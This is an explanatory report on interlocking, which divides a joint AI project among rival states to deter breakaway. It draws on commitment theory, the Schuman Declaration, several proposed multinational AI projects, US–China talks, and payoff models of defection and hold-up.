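# Dividing a Joint AI Project Among Rival States to Deter Breakaway

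## What is the idea, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Interlocking is a way of organising a joint project among states that do not trust one another. Each member controls a part that the others need and cannot quickly replace, so a member that leaves cannot use the whole until it has rebuilt what its partners supplied. European governments have shared out the building of rockets and airliners for decades, mostly for money and jobs. With advanced artificial intelligence, the purpose would instead be to keep any partner from taking the joint work and racing ahead alone.

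Suppose two rival states set up a joint AI project. They split the bill, train a single model and promise each other that neither will build one separately. Both prefer this to a race, which would cost each of them more and push both to cut corners on safety. Three years later, the project has a model well ahead of anything outside it, and engineers from both countries know how it works. Either government could now copy the files, bring its people home and continue in its own data centres, keeping the benefit of its partner's money and ideas. Leaving would be very tempting if advanced AI gives a large military or economic advantage to whoever has it first. Even a government that isn't seeking that advantage might leave for fear that the other will leave first.

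Defection means breaking an agreement to gain an advantage over the partners. Breakout means leaving the project, openly or in secret, to build advanced AI alone.

Each government can promise not to break out, but it makes the promise when it wants the other's money and talent, and the temptation to break it comes later, when it already has them. The partner can see this from the start, so it discounts the promise and either stays out or joins while quietly preparing a breakout of its own. This is the commitment problem. Others won't believe a promise if its maker will later gain by breaking it, even if its maker is sincere, so both sides can lose a bargain they both wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through, and international treaties are among the cases where that belief is essential and hard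 to establish. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise believable by ensuring that its maker would be worse off for breaking it.

### Hostages and torn maps

Private parties can use the law to make binding promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a company's "right" to be sued is worth having, because without it nobody would lend to the company or sign a contract with it. A party needs to be able to make a binding promise, he wrote, "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat", but some people cannot make one however much they want to. His example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but both know that once free he would have every reason to go to the police. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could make his promise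 believable by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail, or by doing such a thing in front of his captor.

No court can enforce a bargain between great powers, just as none can enforce one between a kidnapper and his prisoner. For such cases, Schelling recommended looking for terms that leave no incentive to cheat, make cheating visible, or carry their own penalty. Enemies used to exchange hostages and drink wine from the same glass. Partners who distrusted each other tore the treasure map in half, or let one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Interlocking divides an industrial programme the way those partners divided the map. Both arrangements fail if one partner has enough resources to succeed without the other's share.

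Schelling also suggested a gentler remedy, dividing the bargain into small steps. Two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment and both have a growing stake in being trusted. Much cooperation between states probably works like this. Small steps help less against breakout, because a single act of cheating might be worth more than all the future cooperation it would end.

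The economist Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea of hostages to ordinary commerce, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) set out the model at length. A supplier can make a component cheaply only if it first buys machinery that is useless for anything else, and the customer may cancel before delivery. In an example using Williamson's equations with invented numbers, the machinery costs 10 and the component costs a further 20 to make. The component is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the customer, who learns its value only after the supplier has bought the machinery.

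With no safeguard, the supplier must charge about 35.5 to break even, because revenue from completed orders must also cover the cost of machinery for cancelled ones. The customer then cancels whenever the component is worth less than 35.5 to it, even though making it would cost only 20, and the deal goes through about 64% of the time. If the customer instead posts a hostage worth 10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels, the price drops to 30. The customer then takes delivery whenever the component is worth more than 20, and the deal goes through 80% of the time. The supplier breaks even either way, so the customer receives the whole gain from posting the hostage. A state that accepts dependence on its partners could likewise benefit, if they would otherwise refuse to join or would demand more for joining.

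The party holding a hostage may come to want it more than the deal. A supplier holding a bond, for example, can provoke a cancellation and keep the money. Williamson therefore argued that a hostage should be worth more to the party giving it than to the party holding it. He also suggested that each firm invest in special equipment that serves the other and keep that equipment on its own premises. Neither firm then has anything of the other's to seize, and if the deal collapses, each is left with equipment it cannot put to good use. This is close to what interlocking would mean for an AI project, except that each part must be useless on its own to the state that holds it, as well as missed by the states that do not. If one member's part is enough to run the project alone, the arrangement has given that member a head start.

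A hostage can also fail because its holder misjudges how much the giver values it. In Schelling's example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy court may be unable to prove that he does not dislike her. In *The Hostage Problem*, David Friedman describes a real case in which King Stephen of England held John Marshal's young son as security for a truce. Marshal valued the boy less than Stephen had supposed and broke the truce anyway, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the child. Interlocking makes the penalty easier to carry out, since the partners of a breakaway state need only stop supplying it, and they have a strong motive to do so. But if they depend on its part as much as it depends on theirs, cutting it off also stops their own project, and they may prefer to negotiate.

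A joint project that interlocks its members gives up the freedom to get each part from whoever makes it best. The economist Matthew Ellman describes evidence that traders sometimes deliberately choose specialised technologies, ownership structures and restrictive contracts that lower average productivity, so that separating will be damaging.

### The Schuman Declaration

The best-known political statement of the idea came on 9 May 1950, when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. Jean Monnet inspired the speech, which was drafted in the utmost secrecy, according to the research centre CVCE in *The declaration of 9 May 1950*. Coal and steel were the raw materials of munitions, and the two countries had fought three wars since 1870. Schuman declared that joining their production would make war between them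 "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible" (European Union, *Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg joined France and West Germany in founding the European Coal and Steel Community, which eventually grew into the European Union.

The strongest claim for interlocking is that it can make war "materially impossible", as Schuman said of his plan to pool French and German coal and steel. His plan pooled decisions rather than dividing production, so each country kept its own mines and mills. The governments would appoint independent people, with equal representation, to a High Authority. It would make decisions binding on the members and see that coal and steel reached every member's market on identical terms. A government set on war could still have seized the mills on its own soil, but it would have lost its partners' supplies and much of its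 chance of rearming unnoticed. These were substantial obstacles, though they fell well short of making war impossible. France and Germany have not fought since, but American troops, the NATO alliance and later nuclear weapons also discouraged war, so the long peace is weak evidence for the pool in particular.

### Trade, inspection and interlocking

Interlocking requires more than ordinary dependence between countries. The prospect of losing trade may well discourage a quarrel, but Williamson confined his argument to cases where both sides have put specialised assets at risk. A country that buys wheat from a rival can buy it elsewhere next month at a slightly higher price, and the rival can find another customer. Even where a supplier is hard to replace, a break may hurt only the buyer. In that case, only the buyer's promise becomes more believable, and the supplier gains leverage.

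Inspection deals with cheating by finding it. Inspectors visit sites or watch the use of chips, and a state that they catch faces whatever response its partners can manage. Inspection alone does little to slow the cheater down, which makes cheating a gamble. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a formal version. A country that secretly pushes ahead has a window of $w$ months in which the others might catch it, and monitoring turns up violations at a rate of $m$ a month, so the chance of being caught in time is

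$$1 - e^{-mw}.$$

If the other states catch a partner cheating, they all return to the race. Otherwise, the cheater achieves its breakout. In the paper's worked example, a successful breakout is worth 2.2 units more than the race, and honest cooperation is worth 1.5 units more. On average, cheating is no better than cooperating once the chance of getting away with it falls to 1.5 divided by 2.2, or about 68%. Monitoring just good enough to deter cheating would therefore still miss roughly two attempts in three, which will not reassure a partner who fears being left behind for good.

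Better monitoring would help, but it costs money and intrudes on secrets. In the same example, the countries would rather race than accept monitoring that produces more than about one finding every 18 months. At that rate, the agreement holds only if the window is at least seven months long. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on limits built into AI chips, also notes that an agreement that rests on verification alone is easier to abandon suddenly. The other side can drop out as soon as it detects the defection, but that helps only if it has not already fallen too far behind.

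Interlocking lengthens the window because a state that leaves must replace its partners' parts before it can go on. The time this takes is its rebuild time. In the formula above, $m$ and $w$ are multiplied together, so making a breakout take twice as long deters as much as making inspectors twice as effective. Interlocking also helps against open departure, where inspection can do nothing because there is no secret to find.

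Inspection is still necessary with interlocking, though. A member can secretly build its own copies of the missing parts while still in the project and leave only when they are ready. The rebuilding is then finished before the other members know it has started. Without inspection, interlocking works much better against a member that leaves on impulse than against one that plans its exit.

### What there is to divide

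An AI project needs specialised chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands, data centres to house, cool and connect them, and electric power, which for the largest sites rivals the demand of a city. It also needs code to prepare data and run the training, and skilled people who know which of many plausible methods actually work. The project produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Dividing some of these things among the partners would deter a partner from leaving much better than dividing others. A power station stays where it was built, and chips wear out and go out of date, so a partner that leaves needs a continuing supply. Skilled people can take their knowledge home. Code and weights are files, and a partner that has copied them once keeps them for good, however hard they were to produce. Several writers have proposed ways to divide an AI project,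 and any such scheme has to rely on the parts that can't be copied.

No group of rival states has yet run such a project, so the evidence has to come from other joint projects. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, to which China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States contribute mostly finished components instead of cash. The European Space Agency, an organisation of more than twenty states, pays for rockets, satellites and probes and steers contracts to each member's firms roughly in proportion to its contribution. Airbus, the aircraft maker, began in 1970 as a Franco-German venture and still builds its wings in Britain and other large sections in France, Germany and Spain. The founders of these projects were not mainly trying to prevent breakaway, and most of the partners were allies, so the projects are better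 evidence of the drawbacks of dividing work than of whether division deters breakaway.

The same questions apply to each of them and to any plan for AI. Could a member that left replace the part it had lost, and how long would that take? Would its own industry make the replacement, or would a third country sell it one? How much expense and delay did the division add, and what secrets did it expose to partners? A part that nobody else can make is the best security against a breakout, but it also stops everyone's work when its maker is late.

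## Who has proposed dividing a joint AI project among countries, and how?

Many writers have proposed that countries build advanced AI together, usually to split the cost, but few have asked how to keep a member from leaving with the resulting AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has given the fullest answer. Its plan is mainly meant to keep the United States from breaking away.

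### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a working note with a draft treaty attached. The author defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together.

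Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The author adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but the author leaves it out of the founding group so that China will be more willing to join. China could buy a share but would not be a founder, because the author presumes that Washington would refuse to let it be one.

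All members would promise to train no frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's permission for any training run above $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the work under contract, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Countries outside the project would receive cheap access to the models and a small share of the equity if they did no frontier training, and would lose all AI-related trade if they did.

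The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other countries and to companies, which would have no votes if they were companies. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's behaviour, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block one.

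The draft treaty omits the founders' veto and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. Votes are allocated by share, but shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone.

The plan would also place half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The switches and split weights are meant to guard against the United States defecting, particularly by taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

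These safeguards have to make up for a large concession to the United States. The proposal puts half of the computing on American soil, partly because electricity is cheaper there and partly to make the project attractive to Washington. American companies would probably also do much of the work. If the United States walked out, it would therefore keep buildings, chips and engineers who know how the model was trained, but it would lose the finished weights and the allied half of the computing. Rebuilding would take roughly as long as training a replacement on fewer chips, probably months rather than years, unless the kill switches kept its own data centres shut down for longer.

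The chip-making founders could lengthen that time by cutting off new chips and lithography machines. The author lists this cutoff among the threats that might push the United States to join. It could also be a penalty for leaving, because under the draft treaty a country that trains frontier models without permission loses its AI-related trade. Over several years, the cutoff would hurt far more than losing one set of weights, but it would do less to deter a government that expected AGI to decide the outcome within months.

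The author calls the note's specifics "almost certainly off-base" and does not plan to continue the line of research it belongs to. The author only tentatively thinks that an international project is feasible and desirable, and worries that it would be an unusual way to govern anything, that bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Such a project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but the author thinks they are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet.

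### Partnerships of allies and middle powers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the American government, its democratic allies and AI companies. The allies would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some European countries such as the Netherlands or France. They would contribute money, chips, energy and talent. The computing clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, and the American government would make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. Belfield thought spreading the computing over several countries would cost more and be harder to secure and monitor. In one experiment he cites, training a small model across separate sites was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower.

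Belfield wants the project to include allies so that they can share its costs, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, contribute resources the United States lacks, and make a secret or reckless decision by one government less likely. He counts on their freedom to leave, because Washington would then have to keep most of them more or less content. Interlocking, by contrast, would make withdrawal painful.

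The allies control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Belfield thinks they could threaten to pool them in a project without the United States. He doubts the threat is very credible, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Depending on a partner for defence can cancel a country's leverage in a joint project.

Some of Belfield's proposed arrangements would make it harder for an ally to leave, while others would make it easier. The project could buy each new generation of chips first, perhaps exclusively, and pass the older ones on to firms in member countries, so an ally that left would be last in line for new chips. The project might also send copies of the trained weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. Inspectors would watch for unauthorised copying, but an ally that decided to leave openly would already have the model.

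Other plans are meant for countries that want to depend less on both the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", which have real strengths in AI but too little money and computing to stay at the frontier alone. The memo's lead drafter works at Oxford, and its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They estimated that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They projected that the leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion by 2028, but noted that another forecaster expected hundreds of billions.

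The bridge powers would pool their computing, data and researchers in a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, because good researchers need to work near one another. Members could contribute in cash or in kind, and their rights to use the results might vary with what they put in. The purpose is to share costs and protect the members' independence. A member that left would lose future access, but the plan does not give each country a part that the others cannot replace. The partnership would also depend on American chips, at least at first, so the United States could stop the project from outside, while the members would have no comparable power over the United States.

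*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a joint company for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, France and Britain. Each would nominate a national company or laboratory, such as France's Mistral or Japan's RIKEN. Together they would pre-train a model, which is the long and costly first stage of building one, and share computing and a brand. Each country would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in its own data centres.

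Tan and colleagues model their proposal on Airbus because it allowed medium-sized countries to compete with large American companies, but they would not fix the division of work as Airbus does. They recommend starting with four laboratories rather than twenty, letting each member's role change as its abilities develop, and having no permanent national quotas, since governments would use quotas to favour their own firms. This advice is sensible for a company trying to sell a product, but it rules out interlocking because any member's role could pass to another. Each country would also own and run its adapted model, so a member that left would take a working model with it.

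*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a joint project founded by the countries of the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Member governments would sit on a board where votes depended partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Countries that hosted a computing hub or the main research site might pay extra. This would spread facilities among members, but the report does not present hosting as a way to keep them from leaving.

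They do consider members that misbehave. The board could suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology or, for serious breaches such as passing that technology to others, expel it. Expulsion punishes a country that still needs the project's future work, but does little to one that has already taken the model and has the computers to carry on. They also point out that members of the original CERN commit to paying for at least seven years before they may withdraw. That commitment is useful among countries that expect one another to obey treaties, but rivals would have to worry that a member would stop paying anyway.

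### Plans that include both the United States and China

The joint AI plan most open to both the United States and China from the start is the single laboratory proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The two countries could champion it together, and every other country could join. It would need a secure site in a neutral place, such as Singapore, and members would share the benefits. Governments would forbid large training runs elsewhere and require cloud-computing companies to enforce the ban. The paper suggested a limit of $10^{24}$ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit.

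Hausenloy and colleagues do not divide the work between countries. They would keep the computers off the internet, separate the scientists into groups that know only part of the research, and forbid them from joining similar projects afterwards. A neutral site would help, because neither rival could seize the laboratory without acting against a third country. But forbidding scientists from joining similar projects is no use if their own government wants them back. As the strongest penalty, members would stop exporting AI chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to any country that broke the rules, including another member. This could deter a country that imports its chips, but would do less against one that makes them or controls the companies that do. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would accept such a ban.

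Rufo Guerreschi comes closest to proposing interlocking as a way to restrain the two superpowers. His *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* starts from a suggestion by a former head of ASML that European countries should aim for mutual dependency in chips instead of complete self-sufficiency. Guerreschi calls his version "mutual assured dependency", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A broad coalition of states would build a shared AI supply chain, drawing on ASML and its German suppliers, with membership open to all countries on equal terms. If the United States and China joined at the same time, their reliance on the chain would produce a stable balance, provided that advanced AI still needed enormous computing power.

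Guerreschi's short essay has the right purpose but leaves out most of the mechanism. Guerreschi doesn't assign particular parts to the United States and China, estimate how long either would take to replace the other's, or explain who could cut off a member and on what grounds. Dependence on a shared supply chain might also be mostly one-sided, if China needed Dutch machines while the United States needed nothing from China.

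*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent plan for an agreement led by Washington and Beijing. It would stop them from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit others. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$, and restrict research aimed at superintelligence.

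This plan relies mainly on inspection. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and each side could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the work by other means.

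Scher and colleagues recognise that a country might break out of the ban quickly because it would still have its chips. They considered a stricter plan to shut down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which rebuilding might take a decade or more. That plan would slow every country's rebuilding without making any of them depend on a partner. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and to rely on inspection and enforcement to deal with cheating. They mention a joint development project under worldwide monitoring only as one possible condition for lifting the ban later.

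None of these eight plans gives the United States and China separate parts of a joint project so that neither can run it alone. Forethought has the most developed mechanism, but it protects allies from the United States, and China would join without holding a share of the weights or a kill switch. Guerreschi wants dependence to restrain both powers but doesn't say which country would hold which part. MAGIC would let both powers build together at a single site, with a ban on development elsewhere. The other plans mostly divide costs, and their authors are often wary of giving rivals any access to the technology. Belfield, for example, leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of five phases, when the allied project would already be running.

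### US–China talks after Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments have so far discussed AI safety. They agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two official texts are nearly the same, but the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The next round was due in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), two days before the leaders met again, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel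 or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on basic safety measures and discussed superintelligence without settling what the word meant, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans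 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

No agreement reported from these meetings concerns joint development. A channel for warning the other side about an incident with one's own models is meant for countries that will keep running separate programmes. The United States also tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the dispute over chips and export controls as unresolved. An interlocking project would require nearly the opposite policy. Washington would have to keep supplying chips to a project that included China, and threaten to stop only if China left.

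## When does dependence on partners make breaking away a bad bet?

A member that leaves a joint AI project may win the race that follows, lose it, or help cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Depending on partners deters a member from leaving only if it makes this gamble worth less than staying.

### The payoff from leaving

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* contains a simple model of this choice. Onni Aarne and James Petrie wrote it for agreements that limit AI development, but a member of a joint project faces much the same temptation. In the model, two states have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it to get ahead. When one discovers that the other has defected, it abandons the agreement too, and they race.

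Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as a war or the loss of control over the AI. Winning is worth $U(W)$. A race ends in catastrophe with probability $P(\text{doom})$. If it doesn't, the state that defected first wins with probability $P(W \mid D)$, which is close to one half if its rival notices at once and higher if the defector can build a long lead in secret.

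The defector gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it then wins. Multiplying those two chances by the value of winning gives its expected payoff, so defection fails to pay when

$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1.$$

Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives the limit on the defector's chance of winning:

$$P(W \mid D) < \frac{1}{U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom}))}.$$

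If $U(W)$ is 1.5 and $P(\text{doom})$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 1/1.35, or about 0.74. Leaving would make sense only if a state thought it was almost three times as likely to win as to lose.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. For the risk of catastrophe, they started from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reasoned that an uncoordinated race would be riskier than that, and that lesser catastrophes also count.

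The result is sensitive to both guesses. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 0.56, so a state needs only slightly better than even odds of winning to be tempted. Also raising the risk of catastrophe to a third brings the limit back to about 0.75. Defection is a bad bet even for a state certain to win if $P(\text{doom})$ exceeds $1 - 1/U(W)$, which is one third when winning is worth 1.5. (The paper misprints this threshold as $1/U(W)$.) Aarne and Petrie admit that this conclusion is unrealistic, because a state certain of winning could slow down and use some of its lead to work on safety.

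When the payoff from defecting is above 1, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Below 1, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma. A state would race only if it expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, but technology that powerful would also bring a serious risk of war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. In their illustration, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state, a race is worth 1 to each, and a state that defects alone gets 2 and leaves its partner with 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than one in nine.

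If governments saw the race that way, interlocking would hardly be necessary. The case for it depends on governments valuing winning more, or fearing catastrophe less, than Katzke and Futerman think they should.

### Adding interlocking to the model

Aarne and Petrie did not apply their condition to a divided project. It extends to one easily, though the figures can only be guesses. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1, and a member that leaves an undivided project has an 80% chance of winning. Leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, so the member leaves. If interlocking cuts its chance of winning to 60%, leaving is worth 0.81 and the member stays.

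The leader's chance of winning might fall because a head start matters less in a longer race. A six-month lead could be decisive if both sides can resume work the day after the split. If each must first spend three years replacing the other's parts, there is time for bad luck, a spy or a better design to wipe out the lead.

Interlocking may not be enough if winning is worth more. At a value of 2, leaving the divided project is worth 1.08 again, and the member goes. Dividing the work also has a price. If duplication and delay waste a share $k$ of the project's value, staying is worth only $1 - k$, and the condition becomes

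$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1 - k.$$

With the payoff from leaving at 0.81, the project survives a waste of 10% but just fails at 20%.

| Project | Value of winning | Defector's chance of winning | Payoff from leaving | Value of staying | Does the member stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1 | No |
| Divided, no waste | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 1 | Yes |
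| Divided, no waste, bigger prize | 2 | 0.6 | 1.08 | 1 | No |
| Divided, 10% waste | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Divided, 20% waste | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.8 | No |
| Undivided, smaller head start | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.945 | 1 | Yes |

The last row shows a risk of dividing the project. The undivided project holds together when a defector would have a 70% chance, but it would break up if dividing it cut that chance to 60% and wasted a fifth of its value.

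Another option is to make the project more valuable to a tempted member. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that is behind could offer concessions to a leader with little reason to join. In the first row of the table, a deal worth 1.1 to the leader would keep it in. The weaker state could accept less than an equal share because it would expect little from a race. Forethought's proposal to give the United States 52% of the shares and half the data centres is a concession of this kind. However, data centres on American soil also raise the chance that the United States would win after leaving, so the concession can increase both the value of staying and the expected value of leaving.

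Aarne and Petrie acknowledge other simplifications, the most important being that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction. Most governments would prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the model implies. If a state valued losing at 0.3, leaving the divided project would be worth about 0.92 instead of 0.81, and a waste of 10% would be enough to break up the project. The model also has only outright winners and losers, although Aarne and Petrie think that averages can stand in for the cases between. A state in the model either cooperates or defects, and any defection its rival detects ends the agreement. Real states might refuse one inspection or quietly research ways around the rules, and an agreement's survival could depend on how well its members handle such cases.

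### The partners left behind

A state that breaks away loses its partners' parts of the project, but they also lose its part, so what leaving gains it depends on who can replace the missing parts first. Suppose one of two members would need three years to replace the other's part, while the other would need only one. The slower member has a good reason to stay. But the division makes leaving more attractive to the faster member, because it could resume work two years before its former partner. In an undivided project, both could carry on immediately after a split.

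On its own, interlocking strongly deters only a member that would rebuild more slowly than the partners it left. Between two equals, it can reduce the advantage of moving first, but it can't push the defector's chance of winning much below one half. Even at one half, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, leaving is the better bet for any government that values winning more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperation. That threshold is near the bottom of Aarne and Petrie's range for governments that want as much territory and as many resources as possible.

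A larger membership makes breaking away alone a worse bet. If nine members each hold one equally difficult part, a member that leaves must replace eight parts, while the others must replace one and can share the work. The others keep this advantage only if they stay together. If five members left as a group, they would have to replace four parts, and the remaining four members would have to replace five.

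Besides stockpiling and rebuilding in secret, a defector can choose when to leave. It might do so just after a large delivery, when its partners have handed over the most and its own next contribution is not yet due. A project that is safe in most months may still fail, because a patient government will wait for the month in which its chance of winning is highest.

The end of the project is especially dangerous. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe the same problem in business. A firm may deal honestly because it wants future orders, but that reason disappears in the last period of the relationship. Its partner can foresee this and stops trusting it one period earlier, which makes that period the last, and so on back to the start. A member that expects the next model to settle the balance of power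 may see that model's completion as the last period, after which it no longer needs its partners. Klein and colleagues suggest bringing in a third party that will still be there at the end, such as an escrow agent or a government. States have no government above them, so they would need a way to keep each member dependent on the others after the model is finished.

### Extortion by a partner

A member that controls an essential part can exploit it without leaving, by demanding more from its partners. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a printing press. The press costs its owner 4,000 dollars a day to pay off and 1,500 to run, so the owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay 5,500 a day. Nobody else would pay more than 3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer only a little over 3,500,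 and the owner will do better to accept than to refuse.

The press owner can also pressure the publisher. A newspaper has to come out on time, so a threat to remove the press is believable even if doing so would be illegal. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally do not.

Their best-known case is General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in specialised machinery. The contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, capped it at what other customers paid and provided for arbitration. Demand for closed cars then grew much faster than expected. General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to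 General Motors' assembly lines. In 1926 General Motors bought the rest of the company. Economists have since disputed whether Fisher took advantage of General Motors, but the case still shows how quickly events can make a careful contract unsatisfactory.

In an AI project, the member responsible for the data centres' power equipment could wait until its partners had installed everything else and then ask for more votes, or for a concession in an unrelated dispute. Penalties for leaving would not deter these demands, because the member does not plan to leave. The other members also could not buy it, as General Motors bought its supplier, because it is a state.

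The usual reply is that a member that withholds its part can expect its partners to withhold theirs. Klein and colleagues agree that firms which buy from each other restrain each other in this way. But this restraint weakens when the parts fall due at different times. A member that has already delivered everything it promised has nothing left to withhold, while one whose part lies on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay delays the whole project, can stop all work at once. The restraint is therefore strongest if every member supplies something continuously, such as replacement chips or operating staff.

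Klein and colleagues' other remedy is to pay a supplier more than its costs, so that it would lose more in future business than it would gain by cheating. The payment has to grow with the potential gain from cheating, so this remedy is expensive when one betrayal could be worth a great deal.

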